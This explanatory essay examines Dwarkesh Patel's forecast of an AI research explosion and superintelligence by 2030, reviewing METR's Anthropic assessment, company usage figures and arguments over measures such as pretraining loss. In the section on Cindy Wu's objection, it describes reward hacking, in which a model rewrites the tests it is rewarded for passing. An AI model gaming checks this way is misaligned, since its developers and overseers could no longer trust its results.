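# How Dwarkesh Patel's prediction of an AI research explosion was received amid talk of an AI bubble

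## What Patel predicted

Dwarkesh Patel hosts the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, a series of long interviews, many with people who build or study artificial intelligence. With Gavin Leech he also wrote *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025. He is not an AI researcher, and has said so when disagreeing with guests who are. On 13 November 2026 he published an essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicting that AI systems will soon do AI research as well as the best people in the field, and that superintelligence will follow by 2030. He called this a wild claim and said he had not believed it a couple of months earlier.

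The essay is part of a debate about timelines, which are forecasts of how long AI will take to reach a given milestone. Patel's timeline depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even better. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, credits I. J. Good with the decades-old idea of an "intelligence explosion", where each gain in ability makes the next one come faster. Smith describes the version from Vernor Vinge's science fiction, in which AI becomes godlike almost as soon as it crosses some threshold. Patel's explosion is slower, taking about a year, and he compares its outcome with human experts.

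Patel uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Other writers set the bar higher. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), for example, uses the word in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* for systems far beyond the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. The difference may matter less than it seems. In a 2025 interview, Limitless Podcast's *Dwarkesh Patel*, Patel argued that a superintelligence would differ in kind from human society because its owners can copy it. They can make any number of copies of a model that has mastered a skill, then merge what all the copies learn back into one. On that view, AI that only equalled the top expert in each field would still outdo any group of human experts.

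### Three claims and their dates

Patel's prediction takes up two sentences of the essay, and it contains three claims:

1. AI systems will be as good as the best humans at AI research in a couple of years, and possibly in a couple of months.
2. Automated AI research, meaning research that such systems do with people no longer needed for most of it, will then pack many years of progress into a single year.
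3. Soon after that, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027, AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

Patel's dates are consistent with each other. A couple of years from November 2026 is late 2028, and a further year of compressed progress ends in late 2029, just in time for 2030. In the fast case, a couple of months from November 2026 is January 2027, and the extra year ends around the end of 2027. The slower case leaves little room for delay. If AI systems catch up with the best researchers in 2030 instead of 2028, or if the burst of progress takes three years, superintelligence will arrive later than Patel predicted, even if he was right about how it would come.

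Eleven days later, Patel specified how much he meant by "so much progress" in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a recorded conversation with his general manager, Max Farrens. He expects one year to bring as much improvement as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, two OpenAI models about six years apart. The year would start from a model one or two generations after GPT-6. He described the end of that year a little more cautiously than in the essay, saying the resulting systems would be generally capable in the way that people are, and "on track to then rapidly become better than humans at everything". Superintelligence in his sense would then come somewhat after that year, but he didn't say how long after.

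Much of the disagreement since the essay has come from readers who accept one of these claims but reject the next. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues for keeping the claims separate in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, which discusses a forecast by a group called the AI Futures Project and the evidence behind it, not Patel's essay. That evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which an independent evaluation organisation examined whether AI is speeding up research at one leading company. Tadepalli argues that such a study is evidence only about whether AI can automate AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often grant that AI may come to do AI research. They doubt the step from there to medicine, law or management, where progress may depend on data that AI research can't supply, and the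 METR report offers no evidence against that doubt.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Patel's essay in *Quickly, There's No Time* and distinguishes the milestones with two terms from the AI Futures Project. A "superhuman AI researcher" can take over AI research and perhaps little else, while a "top-expert-dominating AI" could do all white-collar work. Mowshowitz expects the first to lead quickly to the second, but the two terms let him state this as a separate claim. Williams instead combines the automation of AI research and the resulting speed-up in one claim, makes superintelligence a second, and adds a third about how fast the world would change afterwards, including factories, hospitals and economic growth. This third claim is separate from all three in the list above.

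Patel predicts that AI will match the best human researchers, but short versions of his prediction leave out most of its content, such as the statement that AI will soon be "driving" AI research. AI could lead much of the research long before it matches the best people. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. If that share rose to 80%, most people would say that AI was driving the research. But the remaining 20% might include choosing which ideas deserve a large experiment, or rescuing a project after the AI has failed at it, and the best human researchers could still be well ahead on that work.

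The other common distortion concerns the word "possibly". A couple of months is the early end of Patel's range, and his central estimate is a couple of years. If no AI system can do what the best researchers do by February 2027, that will rule out only the early end. The end of 2028 is a much better time to check his forecast. He also called superintelligence in 2027 plausible, but did not make it his main forecast.

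### What he thought before

By his own account, Patel had spent the previous year and a half as one of the main people arguing that AI models lack basic learning abilities, and that this limits how useful they are. He set out the argument in a June 2025 post on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours making small tools for his podcast, built from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. He rated the results five out of ten, but was more bothered that the models never improved. A human editor notices mistakes, learns the boss's tastes and gets better over months, whereas a model starts each session with the same abilities. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, sending that student away, and giving written notes to the next.

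Patel built his 2025 forecasts around this missing ability, called continual learning. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing people for receipts. He gave the same odds that AI could learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. His example was a video editor who understands the channel and its audience after six months. He stressed how unsure he was, and thought superintelligence in 2028 was a real possibility. Part of his reason was that the computing power used to train the leading systems had been growing more than fourfold a year, which he did not think could continue past 2030. He therefore thought the big breakthrough would come either this decade or, quite possibly, much later. In the 2025 interview, he put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040 at 60%, according to the Limitless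 Podcast notes.

Two replies to the June post anticipated the position Patel holds now. One respondent, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself, argued that continual learning might seem as far off as 2032, but that once AI took over AI research, progress would speed up so much that continual learning would arrive within the same year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that full automation of AI research would probably come before AI could learn on the job as efficiently as the best humans.

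Patel rejected this line of thought in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which a crosspost titled *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term* dates to 2 December. He found it "super implausible" that a million copies of an automated researcher, without a child's learning abilities, would work out how to learn from experience, a problem that had stumped people for the better part of a century. He also thought the AI companies' behaviour showed that they didn't expect an automated researcher soon. They were paying to train models to browse the web and use Excel, which would be a waste of money if one were about to make that training unnecessary. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years, and AGI, which he defined as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, to arrive "in the next decade or two".

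The only source for his view in early 2026 is his recollection in the November essay that he would "probably" have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Most of his older dates are for AGI or for learning on the job, so they are not exactly comparable with the new one. But superintelligence as he defines it is harder to reach, so the move from "a decade or two" to "by 2030" is, if anything, larger than it looks.

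### What changed his mind

Patel says the change happened in the three months before the essay, and credits it to arguing with people and watching what AI did in mathematics. Some of the arguing took place on his podcast. On 11 September he released *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), with John Schulman, Charlie O'Neill and Beren Millidge, whom he had quoted in December on how much benchmark progress was due to experts the companies paid to write practice questions. A week later he released an episode with the researcher Noam Brown, in which they discussed what the sudden progress in mathematics implies for automating AI research.

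Mathematics is a verifiable domain, a field in which people can check a proposed answer quickly and reliably. Two years before the essay, AI models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. By the autumn of 2026, a model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million. Patel came to think that AI research is verifiable enough for similarly fast progress to happen there. A laboratory that changes its training recipe can measure the result, for instance by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Such numbers are proxy measures for the real goal, greater intelligence, which is harder to measure.

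Patel did not change his mind about how limited today's models are. One commenter said the essay did not match what they saw at work, and asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day. Patel largely agreed about the present, replying that current systems are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but "can't be my video editor". He had set the same video-editor test in June 2025.

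In December 2025, Patel thought that automated researchers would not get to AGI because they lacked human-like learning. He now thinks that systems with the same weakness can do AI research anyway, because so much of the work can be measured, and that their research will then remove the weakness. He suggests measuring human-like learning directly, by how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. If such measures capture less of AI research than he thinks, his December objection still applies in full.

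### Dates

- 5 November 2026: METR publishes its assessment of Anthropic, from which the company has redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main finding, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, sums it up, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.
- 12 November: NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, announces that its founder, Jensen Huang, has resigned as president, chief executive and board member. The board had accepted the resignation the day before, and the company gave no reason, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). The news came amid talk of an AI bubble, meaning prices and investment in AI that later earnings will not justify.
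- 13 November: Patel publishes the essay.
- 24 November: Patel replies to objections.
- 27 November: In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel hosts Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil at around 20%.

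## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Before turning to what he calls the more speculative parts of his argument, Patel says there is plenty of evidence that AI is already speeding up AI progress dramatically at the leading companies. He gives three figures, all published since early September. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled. OpenAI reported that the heaviest AI users among its researchers were using seven times as much AI as a few months earlier. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. Only METR's figure measures how fast AI is improving, while the other two describe how much the companies use AI and what for.

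### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited the nonprofit METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, a little less than the three months Patel mentions. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

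METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. It compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose from October 2025 onwards. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). At the later rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

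The result depends a good deal on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful for measuring progress, because the best models now get most of the questions right. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that METR's tests of public models have the same problem, with research abilities getting harder to measure as they grow.

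METR judges overall that the pace has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff on the project, so it was apparently not unanimous. Patel repeats the central figure without the range, although "dramatically" would be hard to defend if the true multiple were 1.3 and an understatement if it were 3.

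People disagree partly because they look at different models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who sees only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and kept its usual pace before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The result surprised many people, though not him. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and several forecasters Mowshowitz follows changed their timelines after reading METR's report.

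### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

Patel quotes METR's view that most of the acceleration is probably due to Anthropic's use of AI. METR's rough guess is 80%, which it calls substantially uncertain.

If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, then AI contributes 0.8 and Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without it. AI therefore multiplies the company's pace by 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. This assumes the causes add together. If they multiply each other instead, AI's factor is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74, so it matters little which reading of "80%" METR meant. The uncertainty about the pace itself matters much more. With the first method, AI's factor is about 1.2 if the pace rose to 1.3, and about 2.1 if it rose to 3.

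METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not raise the pace of AI progress, though it thinks other causes besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, at around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. The companies were also using more compute for each answer and doing more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. None of these changes required AI to do research. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

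Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit. He published this two weeks after Patel's essay, but his subject is METR's report. The training compute that METR ruled out goes into building models. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if AI lets them produce ideas faster, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

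software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If labour (from people and AI together) and experiment compute both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. AI's share is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that it is under half. He adds that the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular formula. In the example above, a share of 50% would mean that Anthropic's pace without AI was 1.5 and that AI multiplied it by only 1.33.

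AI arguably deserves credit for the extra compute too, since Anthropic would have had less use for it if its researchers had been slower. That is a reasonable way to assign credit for the past year, but it is less helpful for predicting the next few years, because having better AI researchers does not by itself provide more chips.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report without METR's agreement, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic said it withheld most of the key evidence because the information could help other AI developers move faster. The missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

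The hidden evidence doesn't necessarily settle the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which gives Lorica some reassurance about the trend. But Anthropic withheld the analysis of bottlenecks, so nobody outside can check it.

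METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

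Anthropic's public statements had been more modest than METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

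The number 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the doubling is plausibly due to AI doing the research. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company said only that it "may imminently meet" it in the filing for its stock-market listing. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

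Anthropic may have wanted to look fast that autumn because it was about to sell shares, but it may also have wanted to look slower than a speedup of 2, its safety threshold. Both incentives are a good reason to prefer an outsider's estimate, even with most of the evidence missing.

### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic estimated how much of its research Claude leads, which is a measure of who does the work. The company used its own models to rate how much Claude was leading, and people still supervised its work.

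Claude graded work it took part in, which is an obvious weakness. A generous grader would make the 26% too high, and there is no independent rating to compare it with. The rise from under 1% in six months is harder to dismiss than the 26% itself, because a grader that was equally generous in both months should have found more than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data is little to base that forecast on, and the last parts of the work may well be the hardest to automate.

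Even if accurate, the 26% figure would not explain METR's result. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work with no human effort and gave no help with the rest. Researchers could then do about 1.35 times (1/0.74) as much as before. Any larger speed-up has to come from Claude's help with the other 74%, where people lead, and the 26% figure doesn't measure that help.

### OpenAI's figures

The OpenAI figure that Patel cites measures spending. The heaviest 10% of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These agents are AI systems that work through a task by themselves, running programs and checking the results. The increase is strong evidence that researchers find agents useful. But spending can also rise sevenfold because a researcher runs ten attempts at a problem and discards nine,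 or has the agent think longer about a question that turns out not to matter.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that Patel cites, OpenAI said that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such numbers, because research has many potential bottlenecks. OpenAI published a second post under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November, five days after Patel's essay. It lists agent use under "Inputs", and lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index under "Outputs". Of these, only the index comes close to what Patel needs, since a laboratory can write more code and run more experiments without learning more.

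The same caution applies to a claim reported in Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day's work by its human researchers. If all of the agents' work were as valuable as the researchers', research would be going four times as fast, but OpenAI did not claim anything like that.

The November post also reports a more direct measure of what agents can do, their success rate on research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. Agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) made this its headline. The success rate varied widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

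Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and people tend to delegate work they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate on all two-to-four-hour research tasks is probably lower than 46%. But people also delegate harder tasks as agents get better, so the rise from 23% may understate how much agents have improved.

In September, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were failing at more than half of the tasks lasting a few hours. Both can be true, because a system can finish some long tasks and still fail at many short ones. Such a system can do a lot of useful work for a laboratory, but somebody has to check the results.

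### Does a faster laboratory mean a better AI researcher?

Patel's first claim is about AI as good as the best human researchers, and all these figures could be right even if AI is not close to that level. AI could double a company's pace by writing code, monitoring experiments and cleaning data while people did all the difficult thinking. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how the scores relate to broader real-world abilities. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

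Cotra's article, which came out a week before Patel's essay, contains the best reply to this. She argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than two, and she gets there in three steps:

1. AI capabilities improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they must improve at more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
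2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore grow by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and a faster pace uses them up sooner. After several months at the new pace, keeping it up takes more labour than reaching it did. This brings Cotra to about 10.

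She means it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day, which is worth much more than having nine extra colleagues. If she is right, AI must be doing more than the routine parts of the work. Suppose it did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and the other 20% took as long as before. The researcher would be only five times as fast. A tenfold speedup requires removing 90% of the time, which would have to include much of what people call thinking.

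Tadepalli's point about experiment compute is a serious problem for the second step. If Anthropic increased that compute as fast as AI increased labour, labour needed to grow by a factor of only 2 to 3, not 4 to 9. The routine parts of the job could account for a gain of that size. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, but notes that it matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI speeds them up about twelvefold. That match is weak support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and concluded that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

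Experiments avoid that problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and it compared two models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with having no AI. The task also had a goal that is easy to measure, since anyone can time a program.

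Another test comes closer to measuring the judgement that makes a researcher outstanding. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described how Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and asked Claude what to do next. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

This is some evidence against the idea that AI only does the routine work, since much of everyday research consists of deciding what to do next. But it falls short of Patel's first claim. Anthropic tested its own model and compared it with a human researcher who was not necessarily one of the best. The test also covered only single next steps, so it can't measure how well a model would decide which problem deserves months of work and a large share of the company's chips, as a top researcher must.

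## Can AI research be checked as mathematics can?

Patel's main argument is that AI may not need a top researcher's judgement to do a top researcher's job. He points to mathematics, where AI has solved problems that defeated the best people for decades while still lacking many of a mathematician's skills. The argument has four steps:

1. AI advanced fastest in mathematics because people can check the answers.
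2. AI research also has measures that people can check, such as pretraining loss.
3. What AI companies want from research is methods that work, and those need little new theory.
4. AI research should therefore fall to AI much as mathematics did.

Most of the disagreement is about the measures, and whether a model that improves them is really getting more intelligent.

### What AI did in mathematics

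Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 a model could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 models were solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though a sceptic could say that nobody had tried very hard to solve those ones. In September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

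The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down after a finite time. *anaguma's Shortform* (2024), a thread with entries up to the autumn of 2026, relays that OpenAI's researchers told Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, that their model had proved such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The system's 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Patel calculated that a person thinking full time would need about 4,000 years to get through that many.

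Buckmaster had spent a year on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had put their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster worried that OpenAI might have trained its model on them. If it did, the proof is still remarkable, but it is weaker evidence of what AI can discover without help.

A week after Patel's essay, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, guiding the approach until, by his account, Claude outpaced him near the end. He published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

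The Riemann proof strengthens Patel's case in one respect, because it isn't a counterexample. He had conceded that AI's progress leaned towards the parts of mathematics where checking helps most, such as finding counterexamples. Navier–Stokes fits that description, since one flow that breaks down would settle it. So does another result he mentions, in which an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n dots can be exactly one unit apart. But the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many cases, and Alpöge and Claude proved that it holds in all of them.

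### Proving theorems and asking questions

All three questions came from people. The philosopher Toby Ord had made this point more generally in an essay that Patel quotes and calls great. Ord wrote that AI is starting to automate proof, but that there is very little evidence that it can ask "powerful questions" or find profound new fields of mathematics.

Patel accepts this but notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He argues that the missing abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, so inventing topology or group theory was worth far more than settling any one conjecture about dots, whereas AI companies want cheaper training and smarter models. He says deep learning, the approach behind modern AI, has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. Working through thousands of random conjectures would be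 a poor way to do mathematics, but the equivalent in AI research could be very profitable.

Patel's answer is good on theory but weaker on how researchers come up with good questions, which they need even if they have no interest in theory. It covers trying a thousand ways to lower a known number, but not realising that everybody has been lowering the wrong one. If a new model turns out worse than expected, the cause might be its data, its size or a bug in the training code, and someone has to think of an experiment to tell these apart. No one has listed the field's open problems with exact conditions for solving each, as the Clay Institute did for its prizes.

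### Could AI have found the transformer?

Patel's example of a discovery that needed no new theory is the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Researchers at Google published it in 2017. Earlier language models mostly read a text one word at a time, which made training slow and let information from distant words fade. The transformer relies on attention, a technique that lets a model compare every word with every other and draw on the relevant ones. Many researchers knew before 2017 that attention could help with both problems.

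Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, has a half-finished blog post explaining how someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel takes this to mean that important advances can go unmade for years even when their parts are already known. He thinks AI is unusually good at combining such parts, because it is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many neighbouring fields. In 2024 he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that knew so much were not making discoveries by connecting what they knew. He now says they are doing so in mathematics.

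Two years may be an overestimate, because the 2017 design also used residual connections, which date from December 2015, and layer normalisation, which dates from July 2016. Both help large networks train reliably. Someone working in mid-2015 would have had to invent them or find substitutes.

Hindsight also hides how many other combinations were possible. Suppose a researcher in 2015 knew fifty promising techniques and the right design used five of them. There are more than two million ways to choose five techniques from fifty, even before deciding how to connect them. Persistence would not be enough to find the right design without some signal showing which attempts were getting closer to it.

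Translation scores provided such a signal. As Patel points out, researchers built the transformer to beat the best translation systems, and it only later proved just as good at predicting ordinary text and generating images. An AI optimizing only for translation scores might have found it without knowing how important it was. This supports Patel, because it means a narrow measure can lead to a very general advance.

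But small tests can also mislead. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods do little or even harm in small training runs and help only in large ones. One example, with made-up numbers, is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a small run and four times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. An AI that tested thousands of ideas in small runs could easily discard that one. Davidson thinks this is only a small obstacle to an intelligence explosion, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress. But the search still takes more compute than checking proofs, since some ideas can't be judged without a large run.

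A fairer test of the claim about the transformer would be to train a model only on text from before mid-2015, give it a translation benchmark and a realistic amount of compute, and see what it invents. Patel suggests a similar test in physics, asking how fast an AI that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

### Who chooses the measure?

The transformer's inventors already had a translation score to aim at. Cindy Wu, replying to Patel's essay on X, objected that getting a good metric to aim at is the hard part. Farrens read her objection aloud in his conversation with Patel.

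Wu argues that before an AI can improve a metric, someone has to define it in a way that avoids two problems. One is "Goodharting", in which a measure stops being a reliable guide once people start aiming at it. The other is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For instance, a model rewarded for passing a program's tests might rewrite the tests. Avoiding these problems requires good data and good environments, meaning the practice tasks on which companies train and score their models. Wu calls this "most of the game of making AGI". The work consists of turning fuzzy concepts into formal ones that a model can be trained on without gaming them, because gaming takes a lot of work to fix later. She thinks Patel avoids the hard problem by saying that AI will simply automate the data.

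Patel splits this into two questions: whether good measures of general progress exist, and whether AI can produce the data it needs to improve on them. On the first, he says that loss on text the model has not seen is "the basis of pre-training progress", not just a stand-in for it, and is very easy to verify. For intelligence more broadly, he suggests tests that would work however the AI was built, such as how fast it masters a video game it has never seen or how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

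He adds that good learning methods tend to be general. Companies first developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other kinds of work. A real advance should therefore raise many scores, so researchers could guard against gaming by distrusting any method that raised only one.

One of Wu's own suggestions, judging AI by open mathematical problems, shows why he is worried, though. By that measure GPT-6 is a genius, yet it still can't edit Patel's videos. It solved a Millennium Prize problem without the exceptional general ability that doing so would indicate in a person.

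Unseen video games are a better choice, because Patel thinks today's models lack the ability to learn quickly from experience. But it would be difficult to keep the games unfamiliar, since a company that wanted a high score could train its model on thousands of games until a new one held few surprises. In his notes to the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, Patel reports that Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online store for computer games, by next year, but Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Beating a game is easier than mastering it as quickly as a person does, so the forecast doesn't invalidate Patel's measure. It does suggest that AI could excel at games, as at mathematics, years before it can do most jobs.

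### Is better data just more machine learning?

Wu's other complaint was about data. Patel agrees that data matters a great deal, but says improving it is ordinary machine-learning work that needs no expertise in other fields. If so, an AI that can do machine learning can also improve its own data.

His evidence is a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, and published two months before the essay. He told Farrens that it covered datasets up to 2026, but the published version stops at 2025. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) examines how much of the progress in pretraining came from better data and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a public model recipe (architecture and training settings) and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations, such as an old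 recipe with new data, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At the largest scale tested, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, while six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. A model trained on the 2025 data needed about a twelfth of the compute to do as well as one trained on the 2019 data. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a new recipe could be useful without new data.

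The improvement in the data fits Patel's argument. The 2019 collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about nine billion tokens after filtering. By 2025, dataset builders were starting with a scrape of the whole internet and training a second model to predict which pages would improve the first, which requires no knowledge of medicine or law. Patel and Han also cite Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many such improvements simply by training models on different data and comparing them.

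The study has clear limits, most of which it acknowledges. Its models were tiny, and a small model can hold so little that the quality of its training text matters a lot. A large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The figure of 3.7 probably understates the recipes' contribution, because much of the work on architectures has gone into making huge training runs possible at all, and small runs can't show that benefit. In the conversation with Farrens, Patel named better synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models, as one of the main improvements. But the written study says that he and Han did not investigate whether synthetic data can extend a collection without making models worse.

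The study also answers only part of Wu's objection, because it covers only pretraining. She was talking about the data and environments that define what a model should aim for, which matter most in reinforcement learning, after pretraining. Patel had pointed out in December 2025 that much benchmark progress came from experts whom companies paid to write practice questions, which is evidence that this later stage needed people from other fields.

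### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss is Patel's best example of a hard measure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

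loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

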